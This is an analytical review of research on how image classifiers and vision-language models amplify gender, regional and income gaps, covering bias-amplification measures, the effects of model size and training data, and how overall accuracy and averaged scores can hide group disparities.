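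Amplification is a poor measure of the gender gap. The classifier with 1.1 points of amplification has a 33-point gap in success rates. With clearer evidence, amplification falls to about a third of a point, but a 14-point gap remains. Amplification depends only on how often each group gets the label, so false alarms can offset missed athletes. A perfect classifier has no amplification, which is why Wang and Russakovsky stress that reducing amplification need not conflict with accuracy.

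Their own experiment gives less evidence that gender drives recognition than the 2017 results might suggest. They trained a network to predict both the objects in COCO photographs and the person's gender. Amplification from gender to object was 0.09 ± 0.17 points, so it may have been zero, while amplification from object to gender was 2.7 points. When they covered the people completely, amplification from gender to object became slightly negative, and amplification from object to gender rose to 4.9 points because the network could predict gender only from the surroundings. In these photographs, the scene influenced the gender label much more than gender influenced the object labels.

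Measured amplification is also sensitive to small changes. The network in the 2017 study labelled slightly too many people as men. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its threshold so that it labelled the right proportion, average amplification on the original measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. They also found that networks trained identically except for their random starting points could be equally accurate but differ noticeably in amplification. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the directional approach to image captions.

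### When better training increases amplification, and when it reduces it

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, invented their groups to avoid the messiness of real photographs. In their main experiments, they used a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, randomly labeled half the classes "positive" and half "negative", and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. They inverted the colors of some pictures and treated the inverted and normal pictures as two groups.

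The researchers controlled the link between group and label by choosing which pictures to invert. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion doesn't change what a picture shows, but in this setting it predicted the label, as gender predicts sport. Inversion was also easy to detect, since a network trained to do so was right 96% of the time. The researchers repeated most experiments with 20 random splits of the classes and used the directional measure.

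The networks generally amplified the link between inversion and the label when there was one. A stronger link usually led to more amplification, until the link was so strong that there was little left to amplify. There was no amplification when inversion carried no information about the label.

Hall and colleagues varied the networks' capacity, meaning how complicated a rule they could learn, by changing the number of layers, their width and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps the adjustable numbers small. Amplification was high when capacity was low or high, and lowest in between. The researchers suggest that a small network relies on inversion because inversion is easy to detect, while a large one can learn both what the picture shows and whether it is inverted, and uses the inversion to become more confident.

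Accuracy kept rising as the networks became deeper and wider, but amplification of the link fell from small to medium networks and then rose from medium to large ones.

Weight decay, a setting that developers routinely tune, shows the same conflict. Accuracy was best at 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would have ended up with more amplification than necessary. The conflict may be small, however, because the tested values were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and these two appear to be neighbours on it. The true best settings could be closer together than these two values are.

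Within a single training run, amplification mostly fell as accuracy rose. Hall and colleagues followed 50 networks through 500 passes over the training pictures, at inversion rates of 20% and 80%. Amplification was strongest near the start, because the networks quickly learned to recognise pictures whose group matched the usual label, while their accuracy on the exceptions began very low and improved slowly. If most of the people pictured playing sport were men, for example, a network would learn to recognise men playing almost at once and women playing only later. For most of the training, accuracy therefore rose because the networks were getting better at the exceptions.

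Late in training, amplification rose again slightly, especially after the researchers cut the learning rate for the last time. The learning rate controls how much each adjustment changes the network's internal numbers. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training pictures, and above a certain number amplification fell. Amplification was also low with very few pictures, perhaps because the networks had not yet learned the link that they would amplify with more.

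This evidence is about as strong as the evidence on network size, but it points the other way. Accuracy and equality mostly improve together between a half-trained network and a finished one, whereas moving from a medium-sized network to a large one might improve accuracy but reduce equality.

Whether a network amplifies the link between group and label can depend on how visible the group is. Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the content of the picture defined the group. The network then weakened the link early in training instead of amplifying it. The researchers also blended pairs of photographs, with one determining the label and the other the group. When the group photograph was faint, the networks weakened the link. As it became more prominent than the label photograph, amplification rose and eventually became positive.

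If the same holds for people, the risk is greatest when gender is obvious and the sport is not, as in a close-up of someone in a tracksuit. It should be smallest in a wide shot of a match, where the game is easy to recognize but the players are tiny. Researchers could check this by sorting a model's errors by how large the person appears in the picture.

Inversion is only a rough substitute for gender. It affects every pixel and is unrelated to the content, whereas gender is mixed up with pose, clothing and setting. The networks also had only two labels to choose from. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only amplification, and that a model that amplified nothing would still reproduce any link in the training data.

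### Many weak cues at once

The threshold effect makes a classifier more accurate, but some reliance on shortcuts is a mistake. Leino and colleagues traced one such mistake to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step. When training data are scarce, gradient descent gives too much importance to weak cues, which are features that are only slightly informative about the label. The errors tend to cancel out if these cues are evenly divided between the labels, but if most of them point to one label, the errors add up and the model gives that label too often.

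Leino and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which both labels were equally common but 1,000 weak cues all pointed to the same one. The classifier gave that label about 74% of the time instead of 50%. They reduced the bias by removing features that had little influence on the answers. In a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive", this cut the overuse of the label from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2 and raised accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%.

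Photographs of men may contain many weak cues of this kind, such as short hair, green surroundings and a small figure. If a model gave each of them slightly too much weight as a sign of sport, together they could make it label photographs of men "sports" too often. This idea extends Leino and colleagues' result and still needs testing, because they measured how often a model used a label overall, not separately for men and women. If it is true, developers could reduce part of men's advantage without losing accuracy.

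### Tests on vision-language models

LLaVA did not learn from fixed labels, so it may not behave like the networks in these experiments. Recent studies of vision-language models have mostly covered gender, jobs or personality rather than sport.

The scene in a picture can affect which gender a model perceives. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated over 800 pictures of workers whose gender nobody could tell, then asked four models to guess it. All four labelled every firefighter male. They also labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Changing the clothing from blue to pink weakened the model's internal association with men.

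One of the four models was LLaVA-v1.6, which adds to the doubts about the gender labels LLaVA gave the generated sports pictures. However, Marin-Llobet and colleagues forced a choice, whereas Dogan and colleagues allowed "unsure". When Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always used neutral words.

Hirota and colleagues tested whether the surroundings in a picture affect measured gender bias. They asked models questions such as whether the person shown could become a salesperson, and compared the answers for men and women. In the PHASE dataset, lightly blurring the background changed the measured difference between men and women by 6% to 29%, depending on the model. For five versions of CLIP, which were tested on picture search, the change was 11% to 43%. These figures give only the size of the change, so they do not show whether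 blurring reduced the bias.

They conclude that current tests reflect responses to such features rather than actual gender bias. That is a fair diagnosis of the cause. But if a model gives worse answers for people in certain surroundings, and women appear in those surroundings more often, women still get worse answers. Blurring the background would help researchers choose a remedy, but the original difference would still be real.

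Some experiments vary the gender in the text instead of the picture. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of a question about a photograph, for example from "male nurse" to "female nurse", and traced which parts of the model responded. The later language-processing layers were generally the most sensitive. The experiment provides little evidence about sport, because the person in the photograph stayed the same.

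The most relevant contrary evidence comes from Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They gave models a few example pictures before the test picture and varied whether the examples showed men, women or both. When a model had to write a caption or choose between "his" and "her", examples showing only men generally led to more mistakes about women's gender, and examples showing only women generally led to more mistakes about men's. After eight examples showing women, one model went from an error rate 27.5 points higher for women to one 27.2 points higher for men.

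When the models had to answer questions about a picture, the gender of the examples made no such difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that it matters only when the answer involves gendered language. Choosing "sports" from a list is closer to answering a question than to choosing a pronoun, so this result counts against the idea that LLaVA labels activities by gender. Even without examples, none of the three models tested on questions did much worse on women, and one had an error rate 6.4 points higher on men.

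However, a few examples in a prompt influence a model much less than millions of training pictures do, and the questions covered many subjects. If gender matters mainly when it is strongly linked to the answer and the picture is unclear, as the threshold example implies, an average over general questions could easily hide its effect. A better test would use ambiguous pictures of activities with as large a gender imbalance as sport has in PHASE, and change only the person's gender.

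## Whether more accurate models have wider gaps

Developers can make an image model more accurate by enlarging it, training it on more pictures, choosing different pictures, changing the training method, or training it further for a particular task. These changes may not all affect the gap between groups in the same way. Researchers have compared many models, but mostly on world regions, household incomes and the recognition of gender itself. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* is closer to the sports case, because it tests how well several models recognise other concepts in pictures of men and women. It reports gender gaps, but this alone doesn't show that the gaps grow as models improve.

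### Europe and Africa in 98 models

The clearest case of widening comes from Richards and colleagues, who studied gaps between regions rather than genders. They tested 98 models on DollarStreet and GeoDE, two collections of photos that people around the world took of household objects and labelled themselves. They measured general progress by each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

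On DollarStreet, models that did better on ImageNet had a larger accuracy gap between Europe and Africa. Accuracy rose for both regions but almost twice as fast for Europe, and the gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. Much of that growth occurred among the weaker models. ResNets, a family of older networks, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model.

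On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its gap. The results may differ from those on DollarStreet because DollarStreet was much harder for these models. A standard vision transformer was right on 23.5% of DollarStreet pictures and 65.4% of GeoDE pictures, with gaps of 17.1 and 4.9 points. Poor photographs are an unlikely reason for the difference, since Richards and colleagues cite earlier work that found consistent picture quality and roughly balanced regions in both collections.

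If Europe's odds advantage stays constant, the gap widens while accuracy is low and narrows once it is high. Let $E$ and $A$ be the accuracies for Europe and Africa. For small improvements, a constant odds advantage implies

$$\frac{\text{gain for Europe}}{\text{gain for Africa}} \approx \frac{E(1-E)}{A(1-A)} .$$

Suppose the transformer's accuracy for Europe was as far above its average as its accuracy for Africa was below it. On DollarStreet, $E$ is then about 32% and $A$ about 15%, and the formula gives a gain of 1.7 points for Europe for each point gained for Africa. On GeoDE, it gives 0.94. These ratios are close to the "almost twice" and "similar" rates that Richards and colleagues observed. The same constant advantage would also triple the DollarStreet gap as average accuracy rose from about 7% to 23%, a rise of about 16 points. Accuracy on DollarStreet actually improved by 18.9 points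 across the models.

This calculation is rough because it uses one model and a guess about where the two regions' accuracies lie around its average. Plotting the gap in log odds for all 98 models could check it. If it holds, the gap between Europe and Africa did not widen in log odds as models improved. It still grew in percentage points, so people in Africa would still have received less of the improvement.

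Richards and colleagues also looked separately at model size and the amount of training data. Neither narrowed the gap. On average, larger models and larger training sets seemed to go with wider gaps, but the uncertainty was too great for a firm conclusion. The smallest GeoDE gap, 2.5 points, belonged to DINOv2, a mid-sized model whose developers had selected its training data automatically for quality and variety. It still had a large gap on DollarStreet. (Retraining only the last layer of another model on DollarStreet pictures narrowed both gaps.)

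A cleaner comparison in the same paper changes only how the network is trained. Each of the five methods below is meant to improve a ResNet's performance on unfamiliar pictures, for example by mixing distorted copies of a picture.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | DollarStreet gap (points) | GeoDE gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| Deep AugMix | 76.7% | 13.5 | 5.2 |
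| Texture debiasing | 76.7% | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.4% | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 16.1 | 4.4 |

All five methods raised ImageNet accuracy. The gap widened in four of the ten comparisons and narrowed in six, and only AugMix narrowed both gaps. Most of the changes are under two points and have no error bars, so some may be due to chance. These results give no sign that more accurate networks reliably have wider or narrower gaps.

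### A hundred times more data

Newer models recognise far more of the DollarStreet pictures. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP-like models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion pictures with text. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so a model with 1 billion different examples was trained on each one 100 times. The comparison therefore separates the benefit of more varied data from that of longer training.

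They measured the gap between income levels on DollarStreet and between regions on GeoDE.

| Model size | Income gap, 1 billion → 100 billion examples | Region gap, 1 billion → 100 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 → 29.0 | 4.7 → 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.7 → 30.4 | 3.2 → 2.8 |
| Large | 32.2 → 32.1 | 3.6 → 2.7 |

The paper concludes that more data reduces disparities in performance. The region gap narrowed for all three model sizes, although for the small and medium models it was wider at 10 billion examples than at the smallest or largest dataset size. The income gap clearly narrowed only for the small model.

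Accuracy levels may again explain part of the difference. On DollarStreet, the large model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.6%, a range in which a constant odds advantage produces a nearly constant gap. On GeoDE, its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, which removed a fifth of the few remaining errors. When errors are this rare, removing some reduces how large the gap can be, and the gap shrank by a quarter.

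Enlarging the model had less consistent effects. With 100 billion examples, the income gap rose from 29.0 points for the small model to 32.1 for the large one, while the region gap fell from 4.4 to 2.7. A developer could therefore report that larger models were fairer or less fair, depending on which gap they measured.

The extra data did help some people who were rare in it. When the researchers tested how well the models matched pictures to captions in 36 languages, going from 10 to 100 billion examples helped languages that were rare in the data more than common ones. Telugu makes up about 0.036% of the data, or some 3.6 million examples out of 10 billion and 36 million out of 100 billion. A shortage of examples may have been holding Telugu back. That explanation is less relevant to women in sport, who are a minority of the pictures but much less rare than Telugu.

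Choosing different data can have the opposite effect. Developers often use CLIP to discard web pictures whose text doesn't seem to match. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared training on 5 billion English examples that passed such a filter with training on 5 billion that had not gone through one. The filter improved results on standard tests such as ImageNet but worsened results on tests of cultural diversity and fairness.

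Google's SigLIP 2 improved slightly on its predecessor, SigLIP, in both accuracy and fairness. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, changed the training method and data, and published fairness results for both models. In all eight comparisons at the same model size and picture resolution, SigLIP 2 was more accurate on DollarStreet and had a narrower income gap. The gap was around 30 points and narrowed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the paper describes the benefit as very minor or absent.

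Within the SigLIP 2 family, larger models had smaller income gaps, though the gap did not shrink with every increase in size. The smallest model correctly identified 50.5% of DollarStreet pictures, with a gap of 33.3 points, and the largest identified 56.9%, with a gap of 28.1 points. The gap narrowed more than the rise in accuracy alone would explain. If richer households had kept the same odds advantage, it would have fallen only to about 32.6 points. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues saw the opposite when they enlarged their models, even though both teams worked at Google DeepMind and used similar designs.

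Gaps may grow as immature technologies improve. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found that text-to-video models depicted attractions about equally well across world regions. However, most scores were only 3 to 4 out of 5, and the paper suggests that the models may be mediocre everywhere, in which case regional gaps could become more pronounced as the models improve. This is only a hypothesis, and it concerns generating video rather than recognising images.

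### Stereotypes in larger and smaller models

For gender, developers often publish a different measure, which is how strongly a model associates men or women with something unrelated. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had their models label random ImageNet pictures as "male" or "female". The models labelled about 85% of the pictures "male", whether they had trained on 1 billion examples or 100 billion.

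Filtering the data for balance greatly reduced one measure of gender bias. Tschannen and colleagues used filters meant to even out how often men and women appear, both overall and with particular occupations. One mid-sized SigLIP model chose "men" for 85.5% of random pictures, and its SigLIP 2 counterpart did so for 57.3%. The income gap on DollarStreet fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 points, but the filters targeted gender, so there was no particular reason to expect them to help poor households. Tschannen and colleagues did not report accuracy by gender, so these results give no evidence that SigLIP 2 became better at recognising what women are doing.

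Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effects of model size, amount of data and source of data. They compared the original CLIP, trained on OpenAI's private collection, with OpenCLIP, trained on 400 million or 2 billion pictures from LAION. Each model had either a smaller or a larger encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. They tested the models on about 11,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, and on 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories.

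The models had to choose between labels that nobody could judge from a picture, such as words for criminals or for good and bad character traits. Because there is no right answer, the study measures stereotyping rather than how well the models recognize activities or gender. Its main measure is skew, the relative difference in how often men and women receive a label. A skew of 0.5 means that one gender receives the label 50% more often.

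With the original CLIP, the larger encoder reduced gender skew for the crime labels from 1.19 to 0.23 on the portraits and from 1.09 to 0.20 on the other pictures. Skew for the character traits changed little or rose slightly. With OpenCLIP, the larger encoder increased gender skew in 10 of 12 comparisons. A larger encoder therefore had different effects in two model families with the same training objective, which supports the paper's view that the data determine how extra capacity affects a model.

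The evidence on the amount of data is weaker than the paper makes it sound. It says that every measure of bias rose when OpenCLIP's training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion pictures, but in its main table gender skew rose in 7 of 12 comparisons and fell in 5. Using LAION instead of OpenAI's collection, at equal size, gave higher gender skew in 8 of 12. (The abstract states the reverse, that LAION improved gender fairness.)

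Skew can also exaggerate changes in rare labels. On the portraits, the larger encoder raised OpenCLIP's gender skew for crime labels from 0.45 to 2.18, almost fivefold. But with the smaller encoder the model gave such labels to only 6% of portraits, and with the larger one to only 3%. If the portraits were half men and half women, the difference between the genders in how often they received these labels grew from roughly 2 percentage points to 3.

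Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness still conflict. They say the model with the best ImageNet accuracy also had the highest rate of crime labels and the largest racial skew. In their table, however, that model gave crime labels to 3% of the portraits, which tied for the lowest rate of the six models. It had the largest racial skew for crime labels on one set of test pictures but not on the other.

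### Recognising gender itself

Two other 2025 studies measure whether a model correctly labels a person as a man or a woman. In *Scaling Laws in Zero-Shot Gender Classification Using CLIP*, Ceschini, de Oliveira Ramos and Jung (2025) tested versions of OpenCLIP. Larger models were slightly more accurate and slightly fairer, but more training data improved neither accuracy nor fairness.

*Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested 266 combinations of model, test set and loss function. The models ranged from a small network with 8 million parameters to a vision-language model with 7 billion. The small network's accuracy was between 60% and 95%, and its gender gap was as large as 40 points. The vision-language model's accuracy averaged at least 90%, and its gender gap averaged no more than 12 points.

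Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that larger models may be key to reducing disparity, but the models they compared also differed in training. They trained the small network from scratch on about 17,000 faces, whereas the vision-language model had already been trained on far more pictures before they adapted it to the task. They also suspect that its earlier training included pictures of some of the Hollywood celebrities in one test set, so some of its advantage may be spurious.

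Even the direction of the gap depended on the test pictures. Models did better on women in a set of Hollywood celebrities and better on men in a set of cricketers, although both sets had equal numbers of men and women. When the researchers gave the small network extra connections that carry information past some of its layers, accuracy tended to rise for women and fall for men.

A narrower gap on these tests doesn't imply a narrower gap for sports. A model that recognises women more reliably could even use gender more effectively as a cue for the activity. The largest networks may have used inverted colours this way in the experiments by Hall and colleagues.

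### The case that better models usually narrow gaps

The best argument that gaps should narrow is that a model's accuracy for men can exceed its accuracy for women by no more than its error rate for women, so the gap must shrink as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

In a 2019 study of face-matching programs, using 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people, NIST found that the most accurate programs made far fewer errors than the rest and reasoned that their differences between groups should be smaller too. In searches for one face among many, the most equitable programs NIST tested were also among the most accurate.

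*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, points out that some highly accurate programs had "undetectable" differences between groups in how often they wrongly matched two people in searches. Several of the top programs also missed fewer true matches for white women than for white men. If accuracy came at women's expense, we would expect the top programs to miss more true matches for women.

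These counterexamples show that greater accuracy doesn't have to reduce fairness, but they are less convincing as evidence that bias has gone. When errors are this rare, a test can fail to detect a difference even if one group's error rate is several times another's. The lower rate of missed matches for white women is also limited evidence, because NIST found much larger differences between groups in false matches than in missed ones. A missed match may mean trying again to unlock a phone, while a false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

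Large differences in error rates between groups have persisted. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one system wrongly matched women 2.5 times as often as men in tests on real faces. Among racial groups, its highest rate of false matches was 8.7 times its lowest. For seven open systems in the same study, the highest group's rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest group's on ordinary photographs. NIST still publishes error rates by age, sex and race for individual programs, in a table last updated in March 2025. NIST notes that missed matches depend strongly on picture quality, so some of those differences may come from the photographs.

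How far the argument applies to sport depends on how close a model is to perfect accuracy. LLaVA already recognised about 70% of the sports photographs when its gap doubled, but the gap doubled because the pictures changed, not the model.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Many products use a general model that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on pictures for a particular task. Fine-tuning could remove a bias the model already had or add one from the new pictures. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) compares models' associations between concepts before and after fine-tuning, using sets of pictures that represent each concept.

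Models that first learned from labelled pictures were more likely to keep their earlier biases, whatever the new task, than models that first learned without labels. Fine-tuning on larger collections was more likely to introduce new biased associations. A large new collection of mostly male sports pictures could therefore add a bias to a sports product even if the general model had little. Like the CLIP comparison, the study measures associations, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned models recognised women less often.

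Jaiswal and colleagues took a network trained on FairFace to reduce bias and fine-tuned it on other faces with several loss functions. The gender gap shrank on five of six test sets, for example from 16.4 to 12.8 points on the cricketers and from 6.8 to 0.8 on one set of celebrities. Compared with the original network, their best accuracy was higher on three test sets and slightly lower on the other three.

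These figures are probably too favourable, because for each test set the researchers report the smallest gap and the highest accuracy separately, even when they come from different loss functions. On a set of standardised portraits, for example, one loss function gave the highest accuracy and another gave the smallest gap. A developer has to choose one model before seeing how it performs in use, and might not get both benefits.

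### The comparisons side by side

None of the table's comparisons across models measures how well the models recognise the activities of men and women. The comparisons marked "stereotypes" or "associations" have no correct answer, so "widened" there means the model treated the groups more differently, not that it made more errors on one of them.

| Study | Kind of improvement | Groups and task | What happened to the gap |
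|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Better models of many kinds | Europe and Africa, objects in DollarStreet | Widened |
| Richards and colleagues | Better models of many kinds | World regions, objects in GeoDE | No clear trend |
| Richards and colleagues | Five training methods | World regions, objects in both collections | Widened in 4 of 10 comparisons, narrowed in 6 |
| Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | More data | Income levels, objects | Narrowed for the small model, roughly held for the others |
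| Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | More data | World regions, objects | Narrowed |
| Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Larger models, 100 billion examples | Income levels and world regions, objects | Widened for income, narrowed for regions |
| Tschannen and colleagues | New training method and data | Income levels, objects | Narrowed slightly |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | Larger models | Men and women, stereotypes | Mixed for CLIP, mostly widened for OpenCLIP |
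| Al Sahili and colleagues | More data | Men and women, stereotypes | Widened in 7 of 12 comparisons, narrowed in 5 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | Different data (LAION) | Men and women, stereotypes | Wider in 8 of 12 comparisons |
| Ceschini and colleagues | Larger models | Men and women, recognising gender | Narrowed slightly |
| Ceschini and colleagues | More data | Men and women, recognising gender | No improvement |
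| Jaiswal and colleagues | Larger models with more prior training | Men and women, recognising gender | Narrowed |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Men and women, recognising gender | Narrowed on 5 of 6 test sets |
| *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* | Fine-tuning | Men and women, associations | Some biases persisted and new ones appeared |
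| NIST | More accurate programs | Demographic groups, matching faces | Expected to be narrower |

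## Why overall accuracy hides the gap

Overall accuracy is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the test pictures. If group $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the pictures and the model classifies a fraction $A_k$ of them correctly, then

$$A = \sum_k s_k A_k .$$

Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the test pictures, and training on average loss weights each group by its share of the training pictures. When women are rare in both sets, a model can fail on them with little effect on either the loss or the test score.

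### When women are few

In the sports photographs that Dogan and colleagues used, women were 9.3% of the people. Every photograph showed sport, so overall accuracy was simply the overall success rate:

$$0.907 \times 70.65\% + 0.093 \times 66.67\% = 70.3\% .$$

With the same shares of men and women, LLaVA's success rates on the generated pictures give 83.3%. (The actual figure was slightly lower, 82.4%, because more of the generated pictures showed women. A fair comparison of two versions keeps the shares fixed.)

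Now suppose that men's success rate had risen as it did, but LLaVA had misclassified every sportswoman. Overall accuracy at the original shares would have been

$$0.907 \times 84.05\% + 0.093 \times 0\% = 76.2\% .$$

A developer who looked only at this figure would see a six-point improvement in a system that never recognised a woman playing sport. With these success rates, overall accuracy could improve in any test where women made up less than about 17% of the people.

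The real change in the gap is much harder to see. If women had gained 13.4 points, as men did, overall accuracy at the original shares would have been 83.7% instead of 83.3%. The doubling of the gap therefore lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 1.2 points either way for a test of this size. In a test of all activities, it would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, because sportswomen are under 2% of the men and women in PHASE.

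Some developers average the success rates of the groups, giving each group the same weight however many pictures it has. This average would reveal a complete failure on women, because it would fall from 68.7% to 42.0%. But it would not reveal the gap, because the actual success rates average 79.9% after the loop, the same as if LLaVA had recognised 79.9% of both men and women.

### When gaps in opposite directions cancel out

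Developers also average over categories, which can hide that a model does better on men in one category and on women in another. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested three models: CLIP, which classifies whole pictures; Detic, which draws boxes around objects; and LSeg, which labels every pixel. They used 25,215 pictures from the Visual Genome collection, each showing people of one perceived gender, and 408 concepts that appeared in at least 50 pictures of each gender.

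For each concept, they compared the models' average precision on pictures of men and of women. Average precision is high if the pictures a model is most confident about contain the concept. All three models had large gaps for many concepts, some favouring men (neckties, for example) and some favouring women. These gaps largely cancelled out when averaged over all concepts.

The researchers repeated the test for CLIP and Detic on COCO, using 1,412 pictures and 76 kinds of object. The gap exceeded 5 points and favoured the same gender in both collections for 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with Detic. This makes it unlikely that the gaps were all noise, although the researchers chose the 5-point threshold themselves and it is not a statistical test. The agreement between models is weaker evidence, because Detic and LSeg both build on CLIP.

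Average precision also depends on how common a concept is. If neckties are more common in the pictures of men, a model that recognised them equally well on everyone would still tend to score higher for men. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect what people were wearing. Hall and colleagues suggest other causes, such as differences between men and women in what annotators counted as a necktie and in how prominent hair was in the picture.

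When gaps favour different groups, averaging them can make a widening gap look like progress. In the PHASE photographs, LLaVA's success rate was 4.0 points higher for men on sports and 11.0 points higher for women on happiness, an average gap of 3.5 points in women's favour. After the loop, it was 8.4 points higher for men on sports and 4.9 points higher for women on happiness, an average gap of 1.8 points in men's favour. Someone who tracked only the average would think the gap had halved, although the gap for sports had doubled.

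Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, stops real gaps from canceling out. It also keeps random errors from canceling, so the average is too high when groups are small.

### When nobody separates the group

Reporting accuracy separately for men and women would still hide a failure that affects only some women, or only people in bad light. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for such failures in models that classify faces by gender. They grouped test pictures by combinations of personal characteristics, such as race and age, and conditions such as lighting, image quality and accessories.

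The largest gap was on UTKFace, a collection of face images, where one network was right 92.3% of the time overall but only 65.9% on its worst combination of conditions. Looking at one condition at a time would not have revealed this, because accuracy was still 86.6% under the worst single condition, bright lighting. On another collection, FairFace, a second network was slightly more accurate than the first overall (93.0% against 92.8%) but slightly less accurate on its worst group (71.4% against 71.7%). That difference is far too small to show a trend, but overall accuracy would not have revealed a larger one.

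Auditors can only combine characteristics that someone has recorded. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used software to find the groups instead. The study examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and sorted about 22,000 test images into 15 groups by their appearance and how the model had classified them. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray.

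One group had unusually many men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy for this group was 89%, slightly above its overall 87%, but it found only about 10% of the group's enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Most of the group had normal hearts, so predicting "normal" was usually right. Measuring accuracy separately for each group can therefore still miss the failures that overall accuracy hides.

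Some of the variation between the discovered groups came from how they were formed. The software used the model's own answers to form them, so it could put most of the confident "enlarged" answers together. One group had a success rate of 98%, but also false alarms on 98% of the normal hearts. Such groups are useful for finding errors, but the differences between them aren't comparable with a gap between men and women, who weren't grouped by the model's answers. Bissoto and colleagues also couldn't explain every group from the recorded information.

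### When the quality score ignores the mistake

Developers often evaluate captioning models with automatic quality scores instead of accuracy. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its picture, and BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words the caption shares with human-written captions. Writing "man" for "woman" changes only one word, so it barely affects either score.

The example pictures that Xiang and colleagues put in their prompts shifted models' mistakes from one gender to the other but hardly changed CLIPScore. After eight examples showing men, the model Phi-3.5-vision got women's gender wrong 1.9 percentage points more often than men's. After eight examples showing women, it got men's gender wrong 2.1 points more often than women's. CLIPScore was 32.0 in the first case and 31.7 in the second. Across all six models, both caption collections and every number of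 examples, CLIPScore never varied by more than 0.67.

A quality score can rise while the gap widens. Giving Phi-3.5-vision two randomly chosen examples nearly doubled its BLEU-4 score, from 18.9 to 35.8, while women's excess error rate grew from 0.1 to 1.3 points. A gap of 1.3 points amounts to about 14 of the 1,065 pictures of women. The higher BLEU-4 score may not mean better captions, because they became half as long and their CLIPScore fell slightly.

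The shift did not appear when models answered questions about pictures, so this kind of concealment is mainly a problem for captions and less of one for a model that picks "sports" from a list.

### Small groups and wide margins

The main objection to reporting results by group is that figures for small groups are unreliable. A success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

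$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If researchers repeated the test many times with new pictures, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. At a success rate of 75%, the margin is 17 percentage points either way with 25 pictures, 8.5 with 100 and 4.2 with 400.

The formula works badly for very small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model recognises all five women in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero. Bissoto and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes choosing the method by group size. For the smallest groups, it uses a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about which rates are plausible.

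A wide interval means that the gap could be large or small, not that there is no gap. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit procedure that makes this uncertainty explicit for models that predict medical risks. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

The sports experiment was too small to reliably detect a change of the size it observed. The standard error of the change in the gap was 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 0.05 threshold, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points. Reliably detecting the observed change of 4.4 points would take about four times as many pictures of each kind, including about 1,400 photographs of sportswomen instead of 330.

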